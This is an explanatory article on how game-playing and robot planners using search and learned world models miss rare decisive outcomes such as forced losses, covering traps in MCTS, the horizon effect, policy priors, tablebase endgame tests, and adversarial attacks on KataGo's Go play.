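# Detecting rare, decisive terminal outcomes in search over learned world models

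## What is a decisive terminal outcome, and how does a planner look for one?

A planning agent is a program that chooses its actions by predicting their results. A chess program tries out moves on an internal board, and some robots predict what their cameras would show after an arm motion. Both need a model of their environment. In a growning number of systems, that model is a neural network that has learned from recorded experience how the environment changes, known as a learned model or a world model. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot planning at Meta, defines such a model as one that an agent can run forward to predict states and use those states to plan.

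A decisive terminal outcome is a final result, such as a checkmate, a crash or an irreversible step, that outweighs everything else a plan could gain or lose. A few of the futures a planner compares end this way, but most differ only by degree. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), the earliest design for a chess program, scored positions by adding up the pieces, with 200 for the king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. One side's other pieces total 39, so capturing all of them can't make up for losing the king. Shannon noted that any value larger than the sum of all the other terms would work as well.

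### States, actions and values

The game of Nim illustrates the basic terms. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from any one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. The state is all the information needed to continue the game, which in Nim is the size of each pile and whose turn it is. An action is a legal move. A reward is a number that follows an action. In Nim it is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. A terminal state is one in which the game stops with a fixed result, as Nim does when no matches are left.

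Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup to a shelf. The state is the position of the arm, cup and shelf, or in practice whatever the cameras show of them. The actions are small motions of the arm and opening or closing the gripper. The designer might set a reward of +1 for a cup on the shelf and −10 for a broken one, and let either event end the episode (one attempt at the task). The designer has to choose where the episode ends because a kitchen task has no set rules that determine it.

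Theorists often represent the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields zero reward from then on. These zeros don't change the total reward, so the same formulas cover tasks that end and tasks that continue indefinitely.

That total is the return, $G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state. The discount can greatly change how much a distant decisive outcome counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of −10 at the thirtieth step contributes about −0.5 to the current return. With $\gamma = 0.997$, a common setting in work on Atari video games, it contributes about −9.

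Nim is unusual in that mathematicians know its exact value function. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other, and every column holds an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11) are an example. Shannon noted that a machine with an exact function like this can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Nobody has such a function for chess or for harder settings such as a kitchen, so planners look further ahead and apply an approximate value function where the search stops.

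### Three kinds of lookahead

Minimax search tries every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and scores the resulting positions. It then carries the scores back to the current position, assuming each side picks its best move. The rule for carrying them back is called the backup. In Shannon's worked example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Computation grows rapidly with depth, because about 30 legal moves per position give roughly a thousand continuations after one move by each side. Shannon estimated $10^{120}$ continuations for a forty-move game.

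Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree unevenly over many simulations. Each simulation walks down the existing tree (selection), adds a new state at the edge (expansion), scores that state with a value network or by playing randomly to the end of the game (evaluation), and updates the average result of every move along the path (backup). In UCT, the classic form of MCTS, selection takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and the constant $C$ controls how much the search explores. The square root grows for neglected actions, so the search occasionally returns to them. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard version, in which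 the program plays the move with the best average when time runs out. Many newer programs also weight the exploration term by a policy prior, which is a network's initial estimate of which actions are worth exploring.

Robots more often use model predictive control. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues, 2017) applied the simplest version to simulated walking and swimming robots. The planner generates many random action sequences, runs each through the learned model, adds up the predicted rewards and picks the sequence with the highest total. The robot carries out only the first action, observes its new state and plans again, which compensates for errors in the model. A common refinement, the cross-entropy method, draws each new batch of sequences from a distribution fitted to the best of the last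 batch. Both *V-JEPA 2* (2025) and its successor RoboJEPA use this method, but score each sequence by the distance between the predicted final state and a picture of the goal.

### Three senses of "rare"

An outcome can be rare in the tree, meaning that few of the possible branches lead to it. If one particular reply to one particular chess move gives mate, that is one continuation in about 900. In Go, where Świechowski and colleagues give roughly 180 moves per position, a particular move and reply make up one continuation in about 32,000. These fractions are poor guides to danger, because an opponent who sees a mating move will play it no matter how many harmless moves are available.

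A decisive outcome can also be rare in the search, because the planner seldom samples the branches that lead to it. Suppose that one action sequence in a thousand brings a robot safely past an obstacle. A planner that draws a thousand sequences independently at random will miss all the safe ones with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. How much a miss matters depends on who chooses the branch. A robot acting alone in a predictable world will not execute a disastrous sequence that it never sampled, so the misses that matter are the rare sequences that would have avoided disaster or achieved success. If an opponent or chance also influences the branch, a disaster that the planner never sampled can still happen.

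Planners therefore try to improve on random sampling. Uniform sampling may be good enough for small action spaces and short plans, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that it scales badly to large action spaces and long sequences of skills. The paper's alternative is to sample around the action that a trained policy proposes. This helps wherever the policy is roughly right, but it also makes any branch that the policy would avoid even rarer among the samples.

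Tree search has the same trade-off. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned those games without being given their rules. In board games, it ran 800 simulations per move. Each simulation adds one state to the tree, so if each side has 30 legal moves, the search cannot visit every reply to every move. In one experiment on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero trained with six simulations per move, so every search left at least two of the game's eight actions untried. It still learned to play well. Selective search evidently works on average, but it leaves some branches unexamined by design.

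Finally, an outcome can be rare in the data the model learned from. Nagabandi and colleagues first trained their model on random actions alone. They noted that these trajectories look very different from the ones a robot follows once it plans, and they then added data from the planner's own runs and retrained. Expert data can also leave out decisive outcomes. Shannon's typical chess game ends in resignation after about forty moves, so a collection of master games would contain few checkmates, even though the threat of mate shapes many of those games.

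Moves that are rare in the training games can also be rare in the search. MuZero does not mask illegal moves inside its search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that it does not need to, because the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. Presumably the same learning also lowers the prior of a legal move that the program never plays, so the search avoids it too. Random exploration during the training games partly offsets this, but it can hardly cover everything.

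### Forced, catastrophic, irreversible

A forced outcome is one that a side can bring about whatever the other side, or chance, does. Shannon defines a chess position as won for White if White can force a win however Black defends. That is, White has a move such that, for every reply, White has a further move, and so on until checkmate. As early as 1914, Torres y Quevedo built a device that played king and rook against king and forced checkmate against any human defence.

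A catastrophic outcome is a loss so large that nothing else in the plan can make up for it. An irreversible outcome is one after which no sequence of actions restores the earlier state. People conflate the two, even though most irreversible steps are harmless. Every move in Nim is irreversible, since the matches never return to the table. Moving a rook in chess permanently forfeits the right to castle with it, which matters little in most positions. A catastrophic outcome can also be reversible. If a delivery robot runs its battery flat far from the charger, its day's work is ruined, but somebody can still fetch it and plug it in.

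The properties can appear one after another, as in the example of the robot moving the cup to the shelf. While the gripper is closed, a broken cup is a possible catastrophe that the robot can avoid. Once the gripper has opened over a stone floor, the robot is in a dead end, a state from which no policy can avoid the bad outcome, even though it has not happened yet. The counterpart in a two-player game is a trap, the position after a mistake that gives the opponent a short forced win.

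Each property calls for a different test. To establish that an outcome is forced, a program has to account for every reply. To establish that a step is irreversible, it has to work out which states it can still return to, which doesn't require rewards. Whether an outcome is catastrophic depends entirely on the rewards, and so on what the designer thought to include in them.

### Where a planner can miss the outcome

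A planner may never visit the terminal state. For example, a minimax search that stops after six moves does not reach a checkmate on the seventh.

The planner may also visit the state when neither the model nor the value function recognises it. In Shannon's example, counting the pieces halfway through an exchange of queens puts White a queen ahead, although Black recaptures on the next move.

A planner can also recognise a decisive terminal state but dilute its value during backup. Suppose Black has 30 replies to a move by White, of which 29 leave White comfortable at +0.5 and one is mate, at −1. After one simulation of each reply, the move's average value is +0.45, whereas minimax would return −1. This happens because UCT gives each move the average reward of every simulation that passed through it, as *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman,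 2012) describes. UCT also selects replies for the opponent, so it returns to the mating reply more and more often, and with unlimited simulations the average falls to the true value of −1. Real searches run a limited number of simulations and may stop before the average has fallen far enough. Świechowski and colleagues use the term "optimistic actions" for moves that look promising, or even winning, until the search finds the refutation.

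Minimax doesn't have this averaging problem, and it examines every position within its depth limit, but that alone doesn't make it play well. Ramanujan and colleagues built a minimax chess program with no knowledge beyond the rules. It scored finished games exactly and every other position by a single random playout, so it detected every forced win or loss within its search depth. UCT, which also used random playouts and examined roughly the same number of positions, scored 96% against the version that searched to depth six. Most positions in a chess game are far from the end, and in those positions the quality of the estimates matters more than detecting every forced outcome within the search depth.

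In model predictive control, many small gains within a single plan can outweigh a modest penalty for a crash. Good plans do not offset bad ones in the same way, because the planner picks the best plan it samples. A score like RoboJEPA's, which uses only the final imagined state, reflects a slip halfway through only to the extent that the slip changes that state. Zholus and colleagues saw robots drop objects. With models of fewer than 2 billion parameters, the gripper often opened by accident after a grasp, while larger models kept it closed. The planner's settings stayed fixed for each robot, apart from a longer horizon on harder tasks, so the models' predictions are the more likely cause. That suggests a failure of recognition, though a qualitative observation cannot settle it.

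### When a learned model replaces the rules

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, was given the rules of its games, and its search used them to generate the next position, list the legal moves, and detect the end of the game and its true result. MuZero uses a learned network for all three. The end of an episode is then predicted rather than known, and the prediction can be wrong in either direction. A search can continue past a checkmate as if the game were still going, or treat a line as finished when a way out remains. Designers handle this differently. MuZero gives terminal states no special treatment during search. RoboJEPA's model predicts only the features of the next camera frame, so a broken cup appears, if at all, as a change in those features, with no signal that the attempt is over.

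Planning with a learned model need not weaken overall play. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. But a rating based on whole games averages over many positions, so it would hardly change if the model misjudged an ending once in several thousand games.

The switch to a learned model also changes how extra computation helps. With exact rules, a search that reaches a checkmate always recognises it, and more simulations help both to reach it and to correct a diluted average. A deterministic learned model that misclassifies a terminal state will repeat the error on every visit, and a larger search generates more imagined states that follow from it.

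## Why can a search that knows the exact rules miss a forced loss a few moves away?

A chess program that knows the exact rules recognises every checkmate it reaches, but it can still play a move that loses by force within a few turns. Because its model of the game is exact, the mistake must come from the search: which positions it visits, how far ahead it looks and how it combines the values it finds.

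### Level-k traps

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) defined this failure precisely in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*. A player is at risk if at least one available move gives the opponent a forced win in k moves. The position after that move is a level-k search trap.

In their experiments, the level counts the moves of both sides. In a level-1 trap, the opponent wins immediately. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the victim replies in any way at all, and the opponent wins, which chess players call mate in two. Levels 5 and 7 correspond to mate in three and mate in four. (Read literally, the formal definition counts only the winner's moves, but that doesn't fit the authors' remark that a minimax search of depth k + 1 finds a level-k trap.)

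The level matters because every theoretically losing move leads to a forced loss at some depth, but the move poses little danger in practice if the winning strategy is too long for the opponent to work out. Ramanujan and colleagues therefore concentrated on levels 1 to 7, where an opponent can find the winning strategy with modest computation.

### How an average hides a fatal reply

Suppose the program can choose between a safe move worth +0.1 and a second move that allows the opponent 30 replies. One reply wins immediately for the opponent, so it is worth −1 to the program, and the other 29 each look worth +0.2. The plain average is (29 × 0.2 − 1)/30 = +0.16, so the second move scores higher than the safe one. Minimax gives the second move −1 because it assumes the opponent will choose the winning reply.

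Monte Carlo tree search weights its average by visits. If a fraction $f$ of the visits below the tempting move go to the killing reply, the average is

$$0.2(1-f) - f = 0.2 - 1.2f.$$

This drops below +0.1 only when $f$ exceeds 1/12, or about 8.3%. An even split would give the killing reply 3.3%.

UCT corrects this particular mistake quickly. After trying each of the 30 replies once, it goes back to the one that won. With the exploration constant of 0.4 that Ramanujan and colleagues used for chess, the next two visits both go to that reply. The reply then has 3 of 32 visits, or 9.4%, and the tempting move's average has fallen to about +0.09.

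Longer forced lines are harder because the killing reply doesn't look like a win at first. If its current average is $v$, again from the program's side, the share of visits it needs is now $0.1/(0.2 - v)$. That is 20% if $v$ has fallen to −0.3 and 50% if $v$ has only fallen to 0. While $v$ is above +0.1, no share is large enough.

To bring $v$ down, the search has to find the winning answer to every defence, then visit each of those answers often enough to outweigh the harmless moves beside it. Selection on the program's own side slows this down, because as soon as one defence starts to look bad, the search switches to another that it hasn't refuted yet, and $v$ stays high. With 30 legal moves at each step, a level-3 trap has 900 positions two moves below the killing reply, and the search has to find at least 30 mates among them. Until it has found some of these, it has little basis for choosing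 the killing reply over the other 29. Each further pair of moves multiplies the number of positions by 900.

In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan and colleagues measured the delay in artificial game trees 20 levels deep, with two moves at every position. One branch at the root contained a forced win for the player to move, and the other was a trap. They set the remaining outcomes so that the trap looked better to a small sample, averaging 0.5 against 0 for the winning branch. When the first samples were misleading, UCT needed an average of 148 iterations to settle on the win if both the win and the opponent's refutation of the trap were shallow, and 3,800 if the refutation was deep. Even when the first samples favoured the correct branch, the deeper refutation raised the average from 36 to 560.

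Part of the delay occurs because old results stay in the average. After $n$ visits with an average value of $v$, the search needs $n(\tau - v)/(1 - \tau)$ consecutive wins to raise the average to a target $\tau$. For example, if the first 1,000 visits average 0, raising the average to 0.7 takes about 2,333 consecutive wins.

The problem is milder for a planner without an opponent. If several continuations are equally good, it can pick one and ignore the rest. An opponent can switch to any defence the search hasn't refuted, so the search has to refute them all. Ramanujan and colleagues concluded that the search effort for two players grows exponentially with the depth of the critical decisions, while for a single agent only the number of those decisions matters.

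### The chess experiments

To find out how common traps are, Ramanujan and colleagues used two sets of 200 chess games. In the first set, a program chose each move at random with probability 1/3 and otherwise followed the evaluation of GNU Chess, a free chess program. The second set came from grandmaster play. In every game, they checked whether the player to move was at risk after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies (a ply is one move by one side).

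They found shallow traps at essentially every stage. In the semi-random games, roughly 7–10% of positions at ply 31 had a trap at levels 1 to 7, and as many as 15% had a shallow trap at ply 47. In grandmaster games, the figure at ply 47 was roughly 12%. These percentages count positions in which a losing move exists, however unnatural, so they don't measure how often a competent player would fall into the trap.

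The next experiment compared the values that UCT assigned to three moves: its own top choice, the top choice of a depth-7 minimax search, and the move that led into the trap. UCT used random playouts and processed about as many positions as minimax would need to find the trap. The correct value for the trap move was −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Trap move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
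| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT didn't rate the trap move highest on any of these boards. At level 1, it rated the trap clearly the worst of the three moves, but with a value far from −1, as expected from a search that stops returning to a move once it looks inferior. At levels 5 and 7, the margin between UCT's best move and a forced loss shrank to 0.010 and 0.007. The table has only one board per level, too few to estimate an error rate, but margins this small leave little protection against sampling noise.

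Ramanujan and colleagues tested whether UCT missed the trap because it visited it too few times. They started the search in the trap position itself, so that every iteration passed through it, and allowed up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The value quickly converged to −1 at level 3 but stayed above −0.15 at levels 5 and 7. Some level-7 runs found the forced win after about five times minimax's effort, but several others never did. They also mention trying 50 times the effort in some cases, but don't present the data.

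UCT spent most of the extra effort searching too deep. In the level-3 trap, it searched no further than depth 3. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time below depth 5, and in the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% below depth 7, reaching depth 20 in places. A minimax search could have proved the loss without examining any of those deeper positions. UCT was following lines that looked promising on average.

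### Soft traps, and why Go is different

A move can be decisive without allowing a quick mate. In their second paper, Ramanujan and colleagues therefore defined a soft trap, in which the wrong move lets the opponent gain at least a chosen amount $\Delta$ within k moves, as measured by some evaluation function. If $\Delta$ is large enough, a soft trap becomes an ordinary trap.

In one chess example, Black is in check. A two-ply minimax search moves the king to the corner, after which White advances a pawn and traps Black's rook. Black can stall for two moves with bishop checks but will eventually have to give up queen and rook for White's queen. An eight-ply search instead blocks the threat with a pawn move. Of 50 complete grandmaster games analysed, 52% contained at least one position where two-ply and eight-ply searches disagreed substantially about the value of the best move. The risk on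 any single move is much lower.

Later measurements suggest that in many chess positions, nearly every alternative to a good move is a mistake. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) sampled chess positions and used the Stockfish engine to estimate what share of the alternatives to a good move would change which side was ahead. In about 40–50% of the sampled positions, the share was above 90%. They counted any change of sign in Stockfish's evaluation, so many of these mistakes may lose only a slight advantage. The figure also doesn't measure how quickly the opponent could prove a win.

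Go has few traps of this kind. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that a chess game ends because of what happens to a single piece, so one line can end abruptly while another continues for dozens of moves. Go is decided by territory across the whole board, which makes such sudden endings highly unlikely or even impossible. The researchers considered this a major reason why UCT had succeeded in Go but struggled in chess.

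Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, tested the idea in Mancala, a game of moving stones around a row of pits, where UCT and minimax both play well. They let a UCT variant play against minimax until terminal positions made up more than about 3 in 1,000 of the positions in minimax's search tree. Two identical, deeper minimax programs then finished the game. Whatever the depth of its opponent, the UCT variant did better in these shortened contests than in complete games. This fits the explanation that terminal positions are the variant's weak point, and unlike a comparison of chess with Go, the evidence comes from a single game.

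The Mancala experiments also compared a version of UCT that backed up averages with one that backed up minimax values. With a reasonable evaluation function, the minimax version won, and its lead grew with more search. With small search budgets, the advantage disappeared when the two versions played only the first 14 plies, where terminal positions are scarce. Minimax backups therefore seem to help largely by passing the values of terminal positions up the tree. They work less well with random playouts, because a single lucky game can determine the value of a rarely visited position.

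### A policy prior can keep a move out of the search

Plain UCT tries every move in a position once before it repeats any. Programs related to AlphaZero don't have this safeguard. They select the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the policy prior and the other symbols have the same meaning as in UCT. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, give 2 and 4 as typical values of $c$. An action with no visits has a bonus of only $c\,P(s,a)\sqrt{N(s)}$, so a small prior can keep it out of the search entirely.

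If a neglected move has a prior of 0.0001 and $c = 2$, its bonus after 1,600 simulations is 2 × 0.0001 × √1,600 = 0.008. A favoured move with a prior of 0.5 and 800 visits still has a bonus of about 0.05, so the search will not select the neglected move even if it assigns both moves the same value.

If all values were equal, the formula would distribute visits roughly in proportion to the priors. The neglected move's share of 1,600 simulations would be 0.16 visits, so its first visit would come after about 10,000 simulations. If the program initially values the neglected move 0.1 below the favourite, the bonus also has to make up that difference, which takes more than 250,000 simulations.

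A killing reply is at least one level below the root, where the count $N(s)$ is even smaller. If 100 of the 1,600 simulations reach the position where the opponent could play it, its bonus is only 0.002. In the earlier example, the search would never visit the killing reply, and the tempting move would keep its value of +0.2.

Even a fair prior can't guarantee that the search finds a decisive line in reasonable time. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a chain of $D$ decisions in which an agent can either stop or continue. Stopping immediately gives a reward of $1 - 1/D$. The reward for stopping falls by $1/D$ with every step, so every reward the search sees before the end favors stopping earlier, but only an agent that continues to the end receives the full reward of 1.

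Orseau and Munos extended the analysis to AlphaZero's selection rule, with equal priors on both actions. For a chain of 20 decisions and $c = 4$, their formula gives a minimum of $2^{256}$ simulations, or about $10^{77}$, before the search reaches the best outcome. (Their worked example gives a larger number, apparently because they used natural logarithms where the formula has base 2.) A breadth-first search of the whole tree would take about a million steps. This is an artificial worst case, and the bound doesn't apply to a program that never visits the same terminal state twice. But it shows that averaging search won't always find a decisive outcome within a practical budget.

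### The horizon effect

Minimax can miss a forced loss because its search stops at a depth limit, not because it averages or neglects moves. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this the horizon effect and traced it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rule that stops the search.

Suppose White's bishop has no escape from an advancing black pawn, and the program looks three plies ahead. After any quiet move, the search finds that the bishop is lost. But if White first offers a pawn that Black has to take, the exchange uses up those plies. The capture of the bishop then falls beyond the search horizon, and the evaluation function counts only the loss of a pawn. The threat remains on the next turn, when the program may give up something else to postpone it again, and it may end up losing far more than the bishop.

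The same thing can happen with checkmate. A program that finds mate at the edge of its search can sacrifice a rook with check, which forces a reply and delays the mate by two plies. If the mate is unavoidable, the sacrifice makes no difference. It does harm when a real defence exists but gives up more material than the delay. For example, giving up the queen might stop the attack for good, while giving up a rook only postpones it. The search chooses to lose the rook, and the real defence may no longer be available by the time the mate is back within the search depth.

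Searching a few plies deeper resolves some cases, but enough delaying moves can push the loss beyond any fixed depth, so chess programmers let the depth vary. A quiescence search continues past the normal limit through captures and other forcing moves until the position is calm enough to evaluate. Kaindl, in *Searching to Variable Depth in Computer Chess*, reported improvements to this method and examined not counting certain moves towards the depth limit, so that a forcing exchange wouldn't use it up. These extensions have to be selective to limit computation, so they can miss threats their rules don't cover. For example, a quiescence search limited to captures will miss a quiet pawn move that traps a bishop.

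### Do better playouts solve the problem?

The UCT programs in the trap experiments were deliberately simple. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups*, Lanctot, Winands and colleagues (2014) found that modest improvements were enough to handle shallow traps in Breakthrough, a game that a player wins by moving one piece to the opposite side of the board. Other researchers had singled out Breakthrough as especially difficult for Monte Carlo tree search because of its traps.

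Lanctot and colleagues changed the playouts so that each side always took an immediate win, prevented an immediate loss where it could, and favoured captures of undefended pieces. This version beat one with uniformly random playouts in 94.3% of games. They then tried and failed to construct a Breakthrough position in which traps would still cause trouble. They reported that random playouts were good enough for shallow traps when combined with MCTS-Solver, an extension that marks positions as proven wins or losses.

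In a level-3 trap, the opponent makes the killing move, the victim replies, and the opponent can then win immediately. A random playout will usually miss that win, but a playout that always takes immediate wins will find it after every reply. The killing move therefore scores −1 on its first visit, as it would in a level-1 trap. A level-5 trap becomes about as hard as a level-3 trap was with random playouts.

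Playouts that look slightly further ahead can reveal more. On a typical grandmaster position, Ramanujan and colleagues found that playouts in which both players used two-ply minimax ranked the moves much as an eight-ply search did. These playouts also revealed the trapped rook in the soft-trap example, which a single two-ply search had missed. Better evaluation alone was less effective. With GNU Chess's evaluation function in place of random playouts, UCT needed 50,000 iterations to play about as well as a two-ply minimax search with the same function.

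Lanctot and colleagues hoped to deal with traps by adding minimax values from an evaluation function to the averages in the tree. This made their Breakthrough program stronger but didn't help solve endgame positions faster in another board game, Lines of Action. They concluded that the benefit must come from something subtler than trap detection. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that a program has stopped missing forced losses.

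Their result is a good reason not to treat the 2010 experiments as a limit on Monte Carlo search in general. It is weaker evidence about longer forced lines, and their failure to construct a trap in Breakthrough doesn't show that the same playouts would be enough in chess. Both remedies also require the search to reach the relevant branch. If a policy prior keeps the search from ever visiting the opponent's winning reply, no playout will start there and MCTS-Solver can't prove the loss.

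## Do the strongest game-playing systems still miss decisive outcomes?

The strongest game-playing systems still miss decisive outcomes, though rarely in ordinary play. The programs in the trap experiments judged positions by random or very simple playouts. The strongest Go programs, and some of the strongest chess programs, also run Monte Carlo tree search with exact rules, but they get their policy priors and value functions from networks trained on enormous numbers of games. Researchers have looked for mistakes by comparing these programs' moves with exact solutions and by training opponents specifically to beat them.

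### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won the first three games of a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the fourth, Lee's move 78 wedged a white stone between AlphaGo's black ones. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79 and eventually resigned. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, as saying that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply only at move 87.

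AlphaGo had assigned Lee's move a very low probability. A forum post by Uberdude, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, relays an interview in which Hassabis put it at less than 1 in 10,000. The technology site Gigaom gives 1 in 10,000 as the chance of a human playing the move. Both may refer to the same number, because DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human experts' moves. With such a small prior, the search would hardly have examined the move before Lee played it.

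This explains why AlphaGo's search hadn't explored the wedge before it was played, but not why AlphaGo went wrong at move 79. By then the wedge was on the board and every simulation started from it, yet the value network kept overrating AlphaGo's position for several more moves. The wedge may not have been a forced win. In June 2016, Aja Huang of DeepMind said the team had fixed the problem, and that AlphaGo would now play accurately after move 78 and keep its advantage.

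### Ladders

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one such point, the defender extends the group to gain a second, and the attacker fills one of the two. This repeats diagonally across the board until the defender loses the whole group at the edge, unless one of the defender's stones is already on the path, in which case the group connects to it and escapes.

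A ladder can run for dozens of plies, and its result can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. People find ladders easy to read because each player has only one sensible move at each step.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presented an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero that played Go at a superhuman level. The system won all 20 games against four top-30 professionals. But according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), it often mishandled ladders, a pattern that even novices learn.

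The trouble probably starts with the value network. If it can't tell a working ladder from a broken one, the search has to follow the chase to its end, and it may not get that far if it spreads its simulations over many lines. KataGo, a later open-source program, gives its network a hand-engineered input that marks the stones a ladder can capture, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes.

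### Endgames with known answers

Chess endgames allow a more systematic test. Tablebases hold the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, so researchers can check each move a program chooses. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, did this for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero for chess. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

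Across six types of four-piece endgame, with 20.6 million positions in total, the mistakes add up as follows:

| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak (early in training) | 2,061,880 | 171,936 |
| Strong | 47,581 | 714 |

Training and search both greatly reduced the number of mistakes. With the strong network, 400 simulations removed 98.5% of the mistakes, leaving about one per 29,000 positions. In three-piece endgames, they removed all of them.

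The remaining mistakes came from positions where the outcome was many moves away. In one position, one king move wins and another only draws. The value network scored the drawing move at 0.91 and the winning one at 0.85, on a scale where 1 is a certain win, and the search favored the drawing move until about 12,000 simulations. In another position, the policy network without search picked the winning pawn move, but the search at first chose a different one. At about 2,200 simulations the search tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 the program played the right move.

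In both cases, the search could reach the decisive line, but the value network failed to recognize it and did little to steer the search toward it. Averaging was slow to correct the error. Haque and colleagues also found that, without search, the network made more mistakes at depths where the tablebase has few positions. That would fit a shortage of training examples, although they didn't count how often such positions occurred in Leela's training games.

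Programs make more mistakes in harder endgames. Haque's (2021) master's thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, extended the tests to five pieces. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) summarises this line of work as finding that some five-piece endgames are far beyond even the strongest available network with deep search. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared a later version of Leela with Stockfish. In won positions with a bishop and knight against a pawn, Leela's network chose a wrong move 3.4% of the time without search, and Stockfish's 4.3%. In the four-piece endgames where the study added search, 400 nodes sharply reduced both programs' mistakes. Stockfish normally searches far more positions than that, so the comparison is weak evidence of its full strength.

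A much larger search can still miss a forced win. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela searched 60 million positions of a chess puzzle without finding the forced checkmate. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a capture on e3 and 7.4% followed the knight check that begins the solution. The policy prior gave the capture 15.8% and the check 7.4%, which explains part of the imbalance. But Leela still searched about 4.4 million positions after the check, so it did not neglect the right first move and must have gone wrong later in that line.

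KataGo has similar trouble in Go endgames. Husna and Müller tested it on 22 composed problems in which White can win by half a point. The strong network chose a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits (simulations). Results did not improve steadily with larger searches. In one problem with a single winning move, the search visited that move but spent nearly all visits beyond the first 25,600 on a losing one. The estimated win rate of every move, including the winning one, stayed below 40%.

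These problems are unusually easy to get wrong. KataGo with 500 visits per move also played from easier winning positions against a solver that plays perfectly, and it kept its win in 90.8% of games from one set and in all games from another.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested how badly KataGo would play against an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses. They trained this attacker by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming the best reply, so it could aim for positions that a good player would escape from but KataGo would not.

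The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo's network into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for scoring. This worked when KataGo used little or no search. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. With that rule, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

A second attacker found a more serious weakness. This attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's value network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicts a win with over 99% confidence. That confidence often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is usually too late to save the ring.

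More search helped KataGo, but slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Increasing this to ten million visits, about 2,400 times as much search, raised its share of wins from about 3% to 28%, but takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so the opponent's win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 80%.

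KataGo fails here mainly because it does not recognise the capture early. The capture is a legal sequence that the search can represent exactly, and KataGo does find it once it is close enough. Before that, the search relies on a network that scores the intermediate positions as comfortable wins, so it presumably gives little priority to exploring the line or defending against it. When Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without, KataGo's internal activations differed clearly in only a few channels of one layer.

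The attack also shows a limit of the earlier explanation of why Monte Carlo search suits Go. Go has no checkmate, but losing a huge group can leave a player too far behind to recover, much like a soft trap.

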